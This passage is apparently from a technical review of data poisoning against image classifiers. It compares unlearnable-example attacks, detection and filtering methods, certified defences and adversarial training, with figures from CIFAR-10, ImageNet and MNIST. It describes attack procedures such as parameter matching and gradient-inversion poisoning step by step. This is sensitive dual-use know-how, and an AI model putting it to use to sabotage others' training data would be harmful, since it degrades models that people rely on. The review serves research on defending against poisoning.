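The two-layer network and the downward shift identified all 18 poisoned datasets, while the linear classifier missed three. In a larger count with more attacks, the two best tests each missed one poisoned dataset and raised no false alarms. The downward shift also works on autoregressive noise with an accuracy of 90.96%, whereas a linear classifier would miss this noise.

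The absence of false alarms is limited evidence because it comes from only three clean datasets, all of varied photographs. A linear classifier can tell handwritten 1s from 7s with an error of a few per cent, so the first test would flag a clean dataset of those digits as poisoned. The 70% limit makes sense only if the victim knows roughly how hard clean data of the same kind would be to classify.

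The test also depends on how the victim trains the simple network. Ordinary shifts and flips can make the test fail with a linear classifier, and stronger augmentation can make it fail with a two-layer network. With random crops, colour changes and conversion to grey, the two-layer network fitted 27.41% of clean CIFAR-10 images and 27.27% of images with robust error-minimising noise, so the test could no longer distinguish them.

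Zhu, Yu and Gao also tried lower poison ratios on CIFAR-10, using five kinds of poison and the downward shift. The test detected all five at 60% and above, two at 40%, and only sample-wise error-minimising noise at 20%, with an accuracy of 70.73%. If the network classifies every poisoned image correctly and 49% of the clean ones, its accuracy reaches the 70% limit when about 41% of the images are poisoned, which is why the test becomes unreliable at around 40%. Lowering the limit would catch smaller shares of poison but increase the risk of mistaking clean data for poisoned data.

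### Separating poisoned images from clean ones

Yu, Zheng and colleagues developed iterative filtering to find poisoned images mixed with clean ones. It relies on networks learning many perturbations faster than they learn the content of the images.

The method trains a ResNet-18 briefly on a random half of the dataset and tests it on the other half. It provisionally treats as clean any images that the network misclassifies, and gives them new labels. In CIFAR-10, where labels run from 0 to 9, a frog's label changes from 6 to 16 if the image seems clean. The next network trains on a new random half, with 20 labels instead of 10. It learns to put clean frogs in class 16 and poisoned frogs in class 6, which widens the gap between them. The rounds continue until fewer than 2% of the images change labels. Some poisoned images still end up in the clean group, so an extra step retrieves them by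 training a network on the images that still look poisoned and testing it on the others.

The table gives the share of CIFAR-10 images that the method sorted correctly, together with the score for giving all the images the same verdict:

| Attack | 20% poisoned | 40% | 60% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error-minimising noise | 83.3% | 88.9% | 95.9% | 98.1% |
| One-pixel shortcuts | 91.1% | 92.9% | 95.3% | 96.0% |
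| Linearly separable patterns | 79.3% | 80.2% | 94.0% | 96.1% |
| Robust error-minimising noise | 79.4% | 82.2% | 85.0% | 90.5% |
| Autoregressive noise | 78.7% | 60.0% | 40.8% | 82.4% |
| Same verdict for all images | 80% | 60% | 60% | 80% |

Iterative filtering works well on most attacks when at least 60% of the images are poisoned. At 20%, it is often no more accurate than labelling every image clean. The error rates that Yu, Zheng and colleagues publish are consistent with these accuracies only if they are shares of the flagged and unflagged images, rather than of the poisoned and clean ones. If so, at 20% the method found about 60% of the images with one-pixel shortcuts, a sixth of those with error-minimising noise, and almost none of those with autoregressive noise. Yu, Zheng and colleagues argue that missing poisoned images matters less at 20% because so little poison hardly affects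 the trained model.

The method did better on larger images. On 100 classes of ImageNet with 20% of the images poisoned, it sorted 88.8% to 93.0% of the images correctly. On CIFAR-100, it sorted 79.2% to 81.3% correctly with 20% poisoned, and 96.1% to 97.5% with 80% poisoned.

Yu, Zheng and colleagues did not test a fully poisoned dataset. With most attacks, the first network would probably classify nearly all the unseen images correctly, so fewer than 2% would get new labels and the procedure would stop. It would then correctly return every image as poisoned, leaving the clean group empty.

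### What the victim can do with the answer

A victim who can reliably detect that a dataset is poisoned can avoid deploying a useless model. They can reject the source and look for other data, which works well if other data exists. A company that wants pictures of frogs can probably find more, but a hospital whose only records have been altered can't replace them so easily. Detection also doesn't reveal the original pixel values, so it can't recover the information in the images.

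The alternative is to keep the flagged images and treat them. Yu, Zheng and colleagues did this with CIFAR-10 images flagged by iterative filtering, which they purified by adding noise and then removing it with a generative model. With 80% of the images poisoned, average accuracy over five attacks was 87.47% without treatment and 90.61% when they purified only the flagged images. Purifying all the images lowered it to 85.91%, mainly because this seriously reduced accuracy under the one-pixel shortcut attack. In a whole-dataset attack, the victim has to treat every image because there are no clean ones to leave alone.

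## What changes when part of the data is clean?

Many victims will have some clean images as well. They may have copied part of a website before its owner began perturbing the pictures, as Fowl and colleagues point out, or they may collect from other sites too. Even a small clean share defeats most whole-dataset attacks. Yu and Sakuma trained a ResNet-18 on mixtures of clean and perturbed CIFAR-10 images. They gave every attack except CUDA a budget of 25/255 and measured clean test accuracy:

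| Attack | 40% poisoned | 60% | 80% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error-minimising noise | 91.9% | 90.1% | 90.9% | 19.2% |
| Robust error-minimising noise | 93.5% | 94.1% | 93.8% | 21.8% |
| DeepConfuse | 92.9% | 91.3% | 86.4% | 14.8% |
| Class-targeted adversarial examples | 91.9% | 90.6% | 87.2% | 8.2% |
| Linearly separable patterns | 92.8% | 91.4% | 88.1% | 19.1% |
| Autoregressive noise | 93.2% | 91.8% | 88.4% | 11.8% |
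| CUDA | 92.7% | 91.6% | 88.6% | 18.5% |

Accuracy was 94.1% with clean images only, so poisoning the first 80% of the images lowered it by at most 8 points. Poisoning the last 20% lowered it by another 69 to 79 points. The same attacks also did little damage with 80% of the data poisoned on the three other datasets Yu and Sakuma tried.

This is probably because the shortcut works only on the perturbed images. In a mixture, the loss on the clean images stays high until the network learns what frogs and trucks look like, which also helps it classify clean test images. If so, accuracy should depend mainly on the number of clean images. In a set of 50,000, a poison ratio of 90% leaves 5,000 clean images, which are enough for about 82% accuracy. A ratio of 99% would leave 500, and accuracy would probably be poor whatever the other 49,500 contained. The published tests described here stop at a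 ratio of 90%, so they don't show how accuracy falls between 90% and 100%.

### What deleting the poison gains

A perfect detector would delete every perturbed image and leave the clean ones. To find out what a victim would gain from this, Fowl and colleagues trained one network on the clean images alone and another on the same images plus untargeted adversarial examples. Huang and colleagues did the same with error-minimising noise. Both used CIFAR-10 and a budget of 8/255:

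| Poison ratio | Clean part alone (Fowl) | With adversarial examples | Clean part alone (Huang) | With sample-wise noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 93.90% | 93.65% | 93.75% | 94.38% |
| 40% | – | – | 92.56% | 93.10% |
| 50% | 92.48% | 92.20% | – | – |
| 60% | – | – | 89.77% | 91.90% |
| 80% | 87.90% | 88.23% | 84.30% | 86.85% |
| 90% | 82.30% | 85.34% | – | – |

Deleting the adversarial examples would raise the victim's accuracy by less than 0.3 points at poisoning ratios of 20% and 50%, and lower it by 3 points at 90%. Deleting the images with error-minimising noise would lower accuracy at every ratio. The perturbed images have almost no effect, except that they help a little when clean images are scarce. At a ratio of 80%, the two teams' results for the same number of clean images differ by 3.6 points, more than the poison changed accuracy in any row.

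Results on the full ImageNet are similar. With half of the images poisoned, Fowl and colleagues measured 61.20% accuracy after training on the mixture and 62.79% after training on the clean half alone. This was the largest gain from deletion in any of their tests. With 90% poisoned, the mixture gave higher accuracy than the clean images alone, 47.81% against 45.18%.

*When Priors Backfire* repeats the comparison for a ResNet-18 pretrained on ImageNet and then trained on CIFAR-10, using six attacks at nine poison ratios from 10% to 90%. Training on the mixture gave higher accuracy than training on the clean part alone in 51 of the 54 cases, and in the other three the difference was at most 0.53 points. At 90% poison, the clean tenth alone gave 67.57% accuracy, while the mixtures gave between 71.88% and 82.97%. Clean data alone gave lower accuracy here than in the tests by Fowl and colleagues,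 which left more room for the poisoned images to help.

BAIT, one of the six attacks, was new and designed for pretrained networks. It gives each class a pattern that makes a surrogate assign pictures of other classes to that class, so the pattern has to override what the network has already learned about such pictures. With every image poisoned, BAIT lowered accuracy to 14.40%, compared with 61.82% for error-minimising noise. When a tenth of the images were clean, accuracy under BAIT rose to 71.88%.

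Imperfect removal can easily do more harm than leaving the poison in. Suppose a detector removes all 40,000 adversarial examples from a CIFAR-10 training set that is 80% poisoned, but also deletes half of the 10,000 clean images. Based on Fowl and colleagues' figures, accuracy would fall from 88.23% to 82.30%.

Whether an attack has failed at 80% depends on what the poisoner wanted. A saboteur has failed because the victim's model works, but people who perturb their photographs to keep them out of a model have largely succeeded, since the model is hardly better than it would be without those photographs. Huang and colleagues make this argument for their noise, although in their results the perturbed images still contribute up to 3 points.

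### Clean data about other people

As with the birds in CIFAR-10, clean images of one class don't teach a classifier to recognise another. Huang and colleagues also tested this with a face-recognition model trained on pictures of 10,575 people. They poisoned all the training pictures of 50 people, less than 0.5% of the total. The model recognised those 50 in 16% of their clean test pictures, and everyone else in 86%. Fowl and colleagues lowered the 16% to 8% with class-targeted adversarial examples. Here too, deleting the poisoned pictures would not help the victim, because no training pictures of those 50 people would remain.

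The protection is weaker if the model only has to decide whether two photographs show the same person. Such a model compares the features it computes for each picture, and it can learn useful features from other people's faces. Huang and colleagues found that it still worked well on the 50 protected people, though less well than on the rest. When they perturbed everyone's pictures, the probability that the model rated a matching pair as more similar than a non-matching pair fell from 99.75% to 53.21%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

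### Steering training towards a bad model

Yu and Sakuma designed parameter matching to do damage even when some of the victim's training images are clean. They argue that the usual two-level optimization problem is poorly suited to such a mixture, because the poisoner tries to raise the loss on clean test images while the victim's training lowers it on clean images of the same kind. They extended older attacks to account for the clean data, but the results were still too weak.

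Parameter matching replaces the goal of raising the loss with a specific bad model, which the poisoner makes by training on wrong labels. The poisoner needs some clean images similar to the victim's, but not the same ones. They start with two copies of a small surrogate network and repeat these steps:

1. Train the first copy for one step on clean images and perturbed images, all with correct labels. This copy stands in for the victim's model.
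2. Train the second copy for one step on clean images with correct labels and on the unperturbed originals with random wrong labels. This copy becomes the bad model.
3. Adjust the perturbations so that the first copy's parameters move closer to the second's, and trim any change that exceeds the budget.

If θ are the parameters of the first copy and φ those of the second, step 3 reduces

‖φₜ₊₁ − θₜ₊₁‖² / ‖φₜ₊₁ − φₜ‖².

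The numerator is the squared distance between the two models, and the denominator is the squared length of the bad model's latest step. Steps get shorter as training goes on, so dividing by their length keeps the adjustments effective late in training. The victim receives only the perturbed images with their correct labels, but training on them has roughly the same effect as training on mislabelled images.

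The accuracy of a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 depended strongly on both the budget and the poison ratio:

| Budget | 20% poisoned | 40% | 60% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 93.5% | 92.3% | 91.3% | 90.9% |
| 16/255 | 92.7% | 91.1% | 83.9% | 78.0% |
| 25/255 | 88.4% | 72.0% | 64.1% | 60.2% |

At the usual budget of 8/255, parameter matching is as harmless as the older attacks. It needs changes of up to 25/255, which Yu and Sakuma still describe as imperceptible, although the studies usually cited to show that such changes are invisible concern 8/255. Yu and Sakuma also consider the attack too weak when only 20% of the data is poisoned, and they recommend poisoning at least 40%.

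A victim who wants to bring the poisoned share below 40% needs more than one and a half times as many clean images as poisoned ones, or more than 75,000 for a poisoned set of 50,000. Yu and Sakuma answer the objection that 40% is a lot by pointing out that anyone with that much clean data could do without the poisoned set. That is a fair answer for someone protecting a whole dataset, but less so for a saboteur, who would have to control 40% of everything the victim collects.

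The attack does not depend on knowing the victim's network or clean images. With perturbations computed on a three-layer surrogate at a ratio of 80%, three other deep networks reached accuracies between 54.8% and 62.6%. Giving the poisoner the victim's clean images lowered the ResNet-18's accuracy only from 60.2% to 57.8%. Blending images and labels during training, the most effective countermeasure tested at this ratio, raised the ResNet-18's accuracy to 67.1%.

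### Finding the poisoned source

Removing the poisoned images would make a large difference against parameter matching. When the poisoner knew the victim's clean images, a training set that was 80% poisoned and included 10,000 clean images gave 57.8% accuracy. In the tests by Fowl and Huang, training on 10,000 clean images alone gave between 84% and 88%. The training procedures differed, but deleting exactly the poisoned images would probably gain the victim at least 25 percentage points.

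Yu and Sakuma also found an easy way to identify poisoned sources. A victim who collects data from several places can train a separate model on each source and compare their accuracy on clean test images. If one source is entirely poisoned, its model has no clean images to learn from and performs very badly. On CIFAR-10, a model trained on a fully poisoned set reached only 19.4% accuracy. The test identified the poisoned source every time in mixtures that were 40% to 80% poisoned overall. The victim can then discard that source.

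The method works because it checks whole sources instead of single images. The victim has to know where each image came from and have clean test images they can trust. Every source must also be large enough to train a reasonable model. Training one model per source is extra work, and the victim ends up not using the data owner's pictures. Yu and Sakuma count both as partial successes for the owner.

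If poisoned and clean images come from the same site, the comparison is less clear. A source that is 80% poisoned might still stand out at around 60% accuracy, but one that is 20% poisoned would reach 88.4%, and the victim could easily assume its pictures were just slightly worse. The test would also expose a source with one of the older perturbations, but discarding that source would hardly improve the final model.

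### How much poison is needed without a budget?

Parameter matching alters existing images within a limit. A poisoner who instead adds new samples, and can make them look like anything, needs far fewer. Lu, Kamath and Yu (2023), in *Exploring the Limits of Model-Targeted Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks*, studied how many it takes to make training end at a particular bad model. If that model has parameters w, training can settle there only if the gradients balance:

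g(clean) + r · g(poison) = 0.

Here g is the average gradient at w, and r is the ratio of poisoned to clean samples. The clean data moves the parameters away from w, and the poison has to cancel that movement.

For logistic regression, a linear classifier for two classes, each poisoned sample can contribute only so much. Lu and colleagues take the product of both gradients with w. For a poisoned sample, this product is

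−t / (1 + eᵗ),

where t measures how confidently the bad model assigns the sample to its label. If t is close to zero, the product is too. If t is large, the model already fits the sample well and the gradient almost vanishes. The product is lowest, at about −0.28, when t is about 1.28. The attacker therefore needs r to be at least w · g(clean) / 0.28. If w · g(clean) is 0.14, for example, there must be at least one poisoned sample for every two clean ones, however cleverly the attacker designs them.

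Some models have no such threshold. In least-squares regression, which predicts a number, one extreme sample can shift the fitted model as far as the attacker likes, so any share of poison is enough in principle. For neural networks, an attack needs at least the threshold share of poison, but exceeding it doesn't guarantee success.

To test this on CIFAR-10, Lu and colleagues first made a bad ResNet-18 by changing its parameters directly, which lowered accuracy from 94.95% to 73.26%. They then looked for images whose gradients would cancel those of the clean data at these parameters, extending to deep networks the idea behind the fastest attack by Koh and colleagues. After training from scratch on the clean and poisoned images together, accuracy was

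- 81.22% with 3% extra images,
- 78.55% with 10%,
- 76.62% with as many poisoned images as clean ones.

Their two-class formula puts the threshold for this bad model at 1.29 poisoned images per clean one. The limit they can prove for ten classes is about a quarter of that, but they found the higher figure a better guide. At 1.29, accuracy was 74.97%, close to the bad model's. The threshold limits how closely training can reproduce one particular model, and an attacker can do much of the damage with far fewer poisoned images. With 3% extra images, this attack lowered accuracy by 13.73 points, compared with 5.54 for the attack Lu and colleagues published a year earlier.

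The attacker in these experiments knows the victim's network design and has the clean training data. The main results on handwritten digits also use pixel values outside the range of real images. When Lu and colleagues restricted the values to that range, adding 3% poison to the digits lowered a small convolutional network's accuracy by 5.87 points instead of 9.55.

Deleting outliers helps only partly here. Lu and colleagues used Sever, a detector that scores samples by their gradients, to delete as many samples as the attacker had added. For the same small network, this reduced the loss of accuracy from 9.55 to 5.55 points with 3% extra samples, but only from 23.80 to 21.05 when half of the mixture was poisoned. Against 3% poison with realistic pixel values, it recovered 1.51 points. A complete list of the poisoned samples helps more. With one, Pawelczyk and colleagues raised accuracy by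 more than seven points through retraining, at a poison ratio of 1.5%.

### Fresh poison at every training step

The smallest share of poisoned data reported to reduce a neural network to random guessing is 1%. *Inverting Gradient Attacks Naturally Makes Data Poisons* (Bouaziz, El Mhamdi and Usunier, 2024) reports this result on CIFAR-10. At every training step, the attacker sees the model's current parameters and adds newly made images to the batch. The attacker doesn't see the clean images in that batch but has similar ones.

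The attacker first computes a harmful gradient. In the most effective version, they take the average gradient of their own clean images and shift each of its values by a multiple of how much that value normally varies between images. They then search for images and labels that produce nearly this gradient. Such images may not exist, because images can't produce every possible gradient, but the search often came close enough. The images need valid pixel values but don't have to look like anything recognizable.

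A small convolutional network, trained with plain gradient steps and simple averaging over each batch, broke down completely in three out of four runs when 1% of each batch was poisoned. Adam, a common training method that rescales each step, prevented the collapse. The best validation accuracy was then 66.3% instead of 67.1%, and reaching it took six passes through the data instead of four. With 20% of each batch poisoned, Adam still reached 62.1%, after 22 passes. Stopping training early and requiring the poisoned images to stay close to real ones also limited the damage.

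Bouaziz and colleagues call this the first data poisoning to reduce a neural network to guessing, which is true only if we exclude attacks on the whole dataset. The 1% is also hard to compare with poisoning 1% of a fixed training set, because the attacker makes new images for every step. Over the planned 50 passes, the attacker would supply about half as many different images as the training set contains.

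Because those images arrive during training, the victim can't clean the dataset beforehand and has to filter each batch. Bouaziz and colleagues tried a filter that keeps the gradients closest to one another and discards the rest, about a tenth of the total. With 1% of each batch poisoned, the filter removed all the poison made by two cruder versions of the attack but let through 92% of the poison from the most effective one.

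## What can be guaranteed when every sample may have been changed?

A filter that stops two versions of an attack but misses a third gives a victim little assurance. A certificate gives more, because it is a proof that a prediction, or a model's accuracy, can't change by more than a stated amount, whatever the attacker does within stated limits. Some certificates cover attacks that change a few samples in any way and leave the rest clean, while others cover attacks that change every sample slightly.

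The median of a list is guaranteed to stay within the range of the true values only if fewer than half of the entries are false. Suppose seven people have heights of 160, 165, 168, 170, 172, 175 and 180 cm. The median is 170. If someone replaces the three smallest numbers with 10,000, the mean jumps to more than 4,000 cm, but the median rises only to 180, which is still one of the true heights. If someone instead adds 3 cm to every height, the median becomes 173. No entry looks odd, and deleting some of them doesn't help because the rest are still 3 cm too high.

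If no entry moves by more than 3 cm, the median can't either. Deep networks trained in the ordinary way have no such guarantee, since pixel changes of 8/255 can ruin them.

### Limits on arbitrary changes

In 1993, Michael Kearns and Ming Li proved that when an adversary completely controls some of the examples, a learner can guarantee an error of at most ε only if the adversary's share of the examples is below ε/(1 + ε). For an error of 10%, the limit is about 9%.

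Suppose two rules for sorting email disagree on only one kind of message, which makes up 10% of the mail. A training set contains 1,000 clean examples, including about 100 of the disputed kind with the correct label. An adversary adds 100 more messages of that kind with the wrong label. The disputed messages now carry each label equally often, so no learning method can tell from the data which rule is correct. If it picks the wrong one, its error is 10%, even though the adversary supplied only 9.1% of the 1,100 examples. This is a worst case over all possible data distributions, and a learner may tolerate more poisoning on an easy problem.

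In *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning*, Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022) conjecture that the number of poisoned samples a defence can tolerate depends on how much data the task requires. If the best possible learner needs n clean samples to classify a given input correctly, the conjectured limit for any defence is N/n poisoned samples in a training set of N, up to a constant factor. With 50,000 samples and a task that needs 500, the limit would be some modest multiple of 100. The attacker in this model knows the distribution of the clean data and can both insert and remove samples.

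In the simplest proven case, a perfect feature extractor has already sorted the images into k groups, and only the groups' labels are missing. A learner needs on the order of k clean samples to learn a particular group's label. An attacker can swap the labels of two groups by changing about 2/k of the data, or 0.2% of the training set with 1,000 classes. Any method that takes the labels from that data will then get both groups wrong.

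Wang, Levine and Feizi give a more general argument by comparing two possible worlds in which the correct answer for some input differs. If the distributions of training samples in these worlds differ by 1% (their total variation distance), they prove that a learner needs on the order of 100 samples to tell the worlds apart, and that an attacker who changes about 1% of the training set can make data from one world look exactly like data from the other. Tasks that are harder to learn from clean data therefore take less poison to ruin. They leave the general case as a conjecture.

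Neither limit rules out a guarantee against a whole-dataset attack, because a poisoner who keeps to a perturbation budget has much less freedom with each image. But a defence that is designed to withstand arbitrary changes can't provide that guarantee.

### Splitting the data and taking a vote

Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, designed a defence whose certificate follows from simple counting:

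1. Add up the pixel values of each training image, divide the total by the number of parts, and use the remainder to assign the image to a part. The assignment depends only on the image itself, so changes to other images can't affect it.
2. Train a separate network on each part, with the images in a fixed order and a fixed random seed.
3. Let every network vote on a test image, and return the class with the most votes. If there is a tie, return the class that comes first in the list of labels.

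Adding or removing one training image changes only one part, so it can change only one vote. Suppose there are 250 parts, and 180 networks vote "cat", 40 vote "frog" and 30 vote for other classes. Each changed vote can move from "cat" to "frog", which narrows the gap of 140 by two. An attacker who adds or removes 70 images can produce a tie at 110 votes each, but "cat" still wins because ties go to the class that comes first in CIFAR-10's list.

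Altering an existing image is more damaging because it counts as removing one image and inserting another. The new pixel total may send the image to a different part, so the same vote tolerates only 35 altered images. If a poisoner alters all 50,000, every network trains only on altered images, all 250 votes may change, and the certificate guarantees nothing. Using more parts wouldn't solve this, because the certificate can never exceed half the number of parts. It would also leave each network with less data to learn from.

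A vote of 180 to 40 is also optimistic for CIFAR-10. With 250 parts, each network trains on about 200 images and is right only 35% of the time. The table compares CIFAR-10 with MNIST, a set of 60,000 handwritten digits. The last column gives the number of added or removed images that the certificate covers for at least half of the test images:

| Dataset | Parts | Accuracy without poison | Changes tolerated |
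|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,200 | 95.85% | 448 |
| MNIST | 3,000 | 93.36% | 509 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 70.16% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 55.65% | 5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 44.52% | – |

On CIFAR-10, nine insertions or removals correspond to four altered images out of 50,000, and this protection lowers the victim's accuracy by more than 20 points. There is no figure for 1,000 parts because the vote is wrong on more than half of the test images even without poison.

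If the lethal dose conjecture is true, partition aggregation with the most data-efficient learner comes within a constant factor of the best possible defence, so improvements would have to come mainly from networks that learn more from less data. Wang, Levine and Feizi doubled the certified robustness on CIFAR-10 without losing accuracy, just by augmenting the training images differently. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) describes an extension of partition aggregation that uses each sample to train several networks. Its guarantee also covers only a limited number of poisoned samples.

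The guarantees are much stronger when the attacker can change only labels. In a second version of the method, Levine and Feizi let every network learn features from all the images without their labels, and divided only the labels among the networks. On CIFAR-10, this tolerated 392 flipped labels for half of the test images, with 89.02% accuracy. For telling ones from sevens, a specialised form tolerated 5,952 flipped labels out of 13,007, or 46%, which is close to the half that the median can withstand. The method assumes that every image is genuine, and unlearnable examples violate that assumption.

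### Limiting the size of each change

A certificate could cover more samples if it also limited how much the attacker may change each one. Zhang, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni (2022) tried this in *BagFlip*, using MNIST images with only black and white pixels. They trained 1,000 networks, each on 100 images drawn at random from the full set, and flipped some of the pixels at random before training. The networks then voted. The random draws leave many networks with few or no poisoned images, and the random flips help hide small changes in the poisoned images that remain.

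With draws alone, the certificate vanished when more than 0.66% of the images were poisoned. This makes sense, because at about 0.7% half of the draws contain at least one poisoned image. Adding the random flips extended the range, as long as the attacker could change only one pixel per image. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the vote classifies correctly and for which the proof covers the stated poison ratio:

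| Poison ratio | Certified accuracy, one pixel per image |
|---|---|
| 0% | 90.72% |
| 0.5% | 73.94% |
| 1.0% | 46.20% |
| 2.0% | 24.23% |
| 2.5% | 5.07% |

The benefit disappears quickly as the attacker is allowed to change more pixels. When the attacker could change eight of an image's 784 pixels, the certificate was almost the same as the one for unlimited changes, which no longer held at a ratio of 0.83%. For backdoor attacks on CIFAR-10, where the attacker also alters the test image, BagFlip gave no useful certificate. It is also poorly suited to invisible noise, because it counts how many pixels change and ignores the size of each change, while a whole-dataset attack typically changes nearly every pixel slightly.

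An earlier method by Weber and colleagues measures how far the pixels move and allows changes to every image. It limits the square root of the sum of all squared pixel changes across the training set. According to Levine and Feizi, the largest certificate for 13,007 images of two digits was only 2 pixels. By the same measure, moving every pixel of those images by 8/255 comes to about 100.

### Following every possible training run

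Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues (2025) certify the training process itself in *Abstract Gradient Training*. Their method covers arbitrary replacement of some samples and bounded changes to any number of them, up to the whole set. At every training step, it computes a lower and an upper limit for each parameter, rather than the single value that ordinary training gives, and no permitted poisoning could push the parameter outside those limits.

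Suppose a parameter lies between 0.50 and 0.52, and its average gradient lies between −0.1 and 0.3 under all permitted changes. Training multiplies the gradient by a learning rate, here 0.1, and subtracts the result from the parameter. The new value therefore lies between 0.50 − 0.03 = 0.47 and 0.52 + 0.01 = 0.53. After the last step, the method checks whether any parameters within the final limits could change a given prediction. If it can rule this out, the prediction is certified. The proof assumes that the attacker can't influence the starting parameters, the order of the data or settings such as the learning rate.

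The limits are valid but often much too wide, because they combine the separate worst cases for each parameter, which no single attack could cause all at once. Sosnin and colleagues measured this effect on a classifier with only ten parameters and 128 training points, where the attacker could flip one label. The fast version of their method took 2.2 seconds and gave limits with a total width of 339.7, while an exact calculation took 54 minutes and gave a total width of 15.3.

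Even so, the fast version produced a guarantee against a whole-dataset attack for a network with one hidden layer of 50 units, which predicts household electricity consumption. The bound on the network's error was still informative when the attacker could change all 10,000 samples, each within a fixed limit. Sosnin and colleagues also credit Lorenz and colleagues with certificates, published in 2024, that cover bounded changes to all training samples.

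These guarantees are hard to extend to photographs. They weaken as networks get wider or deeper, and the usual loss for problems with several classes loosens the limits further. When Sosnin and colleagues tested flipped labels on MNIST, partition aggregation gave stronger guarantees than their own method in every case, but it needed about 20 hours to train 3,000 networks, while their method took seconds. For retinal scans, they considered poison ratios of up to 10% per batch and trained only the last layer of the network.

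A certificate has to hold against every permitted attack, including those that researchers have already carried out. Fowl and colleagues' attack reduced the accuracy of an ordinary ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 to 6.25% at a budget of 8/255, so even tighter mathematics could not guarantee more for that classifier at that budget. A victim who wants a useful guarantee has to train differently, for example with adversarial training, which has its own theoretical bound.

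### What the poisoner can guarantee

People who perturb their own photographs want the opposite guarantee, an upper limit on what anyone can learn from those photographs. Low accuracy in a few experiments doesn't provide that limit, because someone else may use a different network or training method.

Wang, Xue and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Unlearnable Data Examples*, give a further reason to distrust such experiments. They started with a ResNet-18 that had been trained on images with error-minimising noise and had about 10% accuracy. They then trained it further on clean images amounting to 5% to 10% of CIFAR-10, while capping the total distance its parameters could move. Accuracy still rose to nearly 80%, so a network that fails on clean images can have parameters very close to those of one that works.

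Ideally, the poisoner would know the highest clean accuracy that any training method could reach using the perturbed data. Wang, Xue and colleagues call this the true learnability of the dataset, and nobody can compute it for all possible models. They therefore certify a smaller set of models, in four steps:

1. Train a surrogate model on the perturbed data.
2. Add random noise to its parameters, drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and measure the accuracy on clean images.
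3. Repeat this many times to see how the accuracies are distributed.
4. Take a high percentile of these accuracies as the upper limit.

The result is the certified (q, η)-learnability. It applies to models drawn with the same kind of noise around any centre within a distance η of the surrogate, and q is the share of those models that must stay below the limit. Moving the centre could make accurate models more common, so the poisoner has to choose a percentile higher than q, namely

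Φ(Φ⁻¹(q) + η/σ),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. For q = 90% and η = σ, this is the 98.9th percentile. If 98.9% of the noisy surrogates have an accuracy of 20% or less, then so do at least 90% of the models around any permitted centre. Because the poisoner can test only a finite number of noisy surrogates, the limit holds with high probability and not with certainty.

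Wang, Xue and colleagues also designed perturbations that lower this limit. These reduced certified learnability on ImageNet by up to 18.9% compared with older kinds of noise. When they disturbed the parameters of the trained classifiers, test accuracy on CIFAR-100 was up to 54.4% lower than with the competing methods.

The certificate holds however the stranger trains, as long as the finished model belongs to the certified set. A network of a different design doesn't have the same parameters as the surrogate, and one of the same design that starts from other random values will usually end up with parameters far from the surrogate's. Wang, Xue and colleagues acknowledge that their certificate covers only some of the people who might use the data, and they try to enlarge the certified set.

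Zhang and colleagues, two of whom had worked on the certificate, warn in their 2026 review that certified learnability may fall well below the accuracy that others can achieve. They add that it is unclear how to make training end inside the certified set without controlling the training process. Someone who publishes photographs cannot control how a stranger trains on them. For instance, the stranger could use adversarial training, which almost cancels the effect of error-minimising noise.

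## Can a different way of training make poisoned data usable?

Adversarial training keeps every image and every label, but alters the images again at each training step. Researchers developed it to make models resistant to adversarial examples. For each batch of images, the victim

1. searches for the small change to each image that raises the network's current loss the most, using projected gradient descent, and
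2. adjusts the parameters to lower the loss on the changed images.

The search raises the loss and the adjustment lowers it, so the victim is solving a min-max problem:

minimise over θ: the average over all images of max L(F(xᵢ + δ; θ), yᵢ), where ‖δ‖ ≤ ρ.

Here ρ is the training budget, the largest change the victim considers. It is separate from the poisoner's perturbation budget, although both are often set to 8/255.

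Adversarial training and poisoning with adversarial examples both fill the training set with such examples, but they have opposite effects. Fowl and colleagues explain that the perturbations in their attack stay fixed, so a network can learn them. Adversarial training computes new perturbations at every step, and these target whatever the network currently relies on. If the network starts to use a faint pattern to identify frogs, the next perturbation will weaken or reverse that pattern, and relying on it will raise the loss.

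### Why the loss on clean images has an upper limit

Suppose a red value in the original photograph was 120 and the poisoner raised it to 128. A victim who considers every change of up to 8 steps from 128 covers the range from 120 to 136, which includes the original value. This holds for all the values at once, so the clean image is one of the victim's candidates, and its loss can't be higher than the highest loss among them.

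Tao, Feng and colleagues (2021), in *Better Safe Than Sorry*, turned this into a theorem. Let D be the distribution of clean data and D̂ the distribution of poisoned data. If D̂ lies within a distance ε of D, then for any classifier f

R_nat(f, D) ≤ R_adv(f, D̂),

where R_nat is the average loss on clean data and R_adv is the average worst-case loss within ε of the poisoned data. The distance is the ∞-Wasserstein distance. Roughly, it is at most ε if one can pair clean samples with poisoned ones so that the labels in each pair agree and no pair is further apart than ε. The theorem also works for errors. If a network classifies 60% of the poisoned data correctly under every permitted change, it classifies at least 60% of the clean data correctly.

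The guarantee holds only if the labels are correct and the training budget is at least as large as the poisoner's. With a smaller budget, the clean image may lie outside the region searched during training, and the guarantee no longer holds. A larger budget keeps the guarantee but makes it looser. The theorem doesn't establish how low training can push the worst-case loss. If that loss stays high, the limit still holds but is of little use. In practice, projected gradient descent finds only an approximate maximum, and the network still has to generalise from a finite training set.

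The permitted changes must also be of the right kind. Tao and colleagues show this with an existing two-class dataset in which each image is a handwritten digit stacked on top of a photograph. A network trained on it normally looks only at the digit. Earlier researchers had tried adversarial training with the same limit on changes to every pixel, but the network still ignored the photograph, and its accuracy was about 52% when the digits were random. Tao and colleagues let the search change the digit freely but not the photograph, and accuracy with random digits rose to 91.2%. A victim who faces an unknown attack can't tailor the search this precisely.

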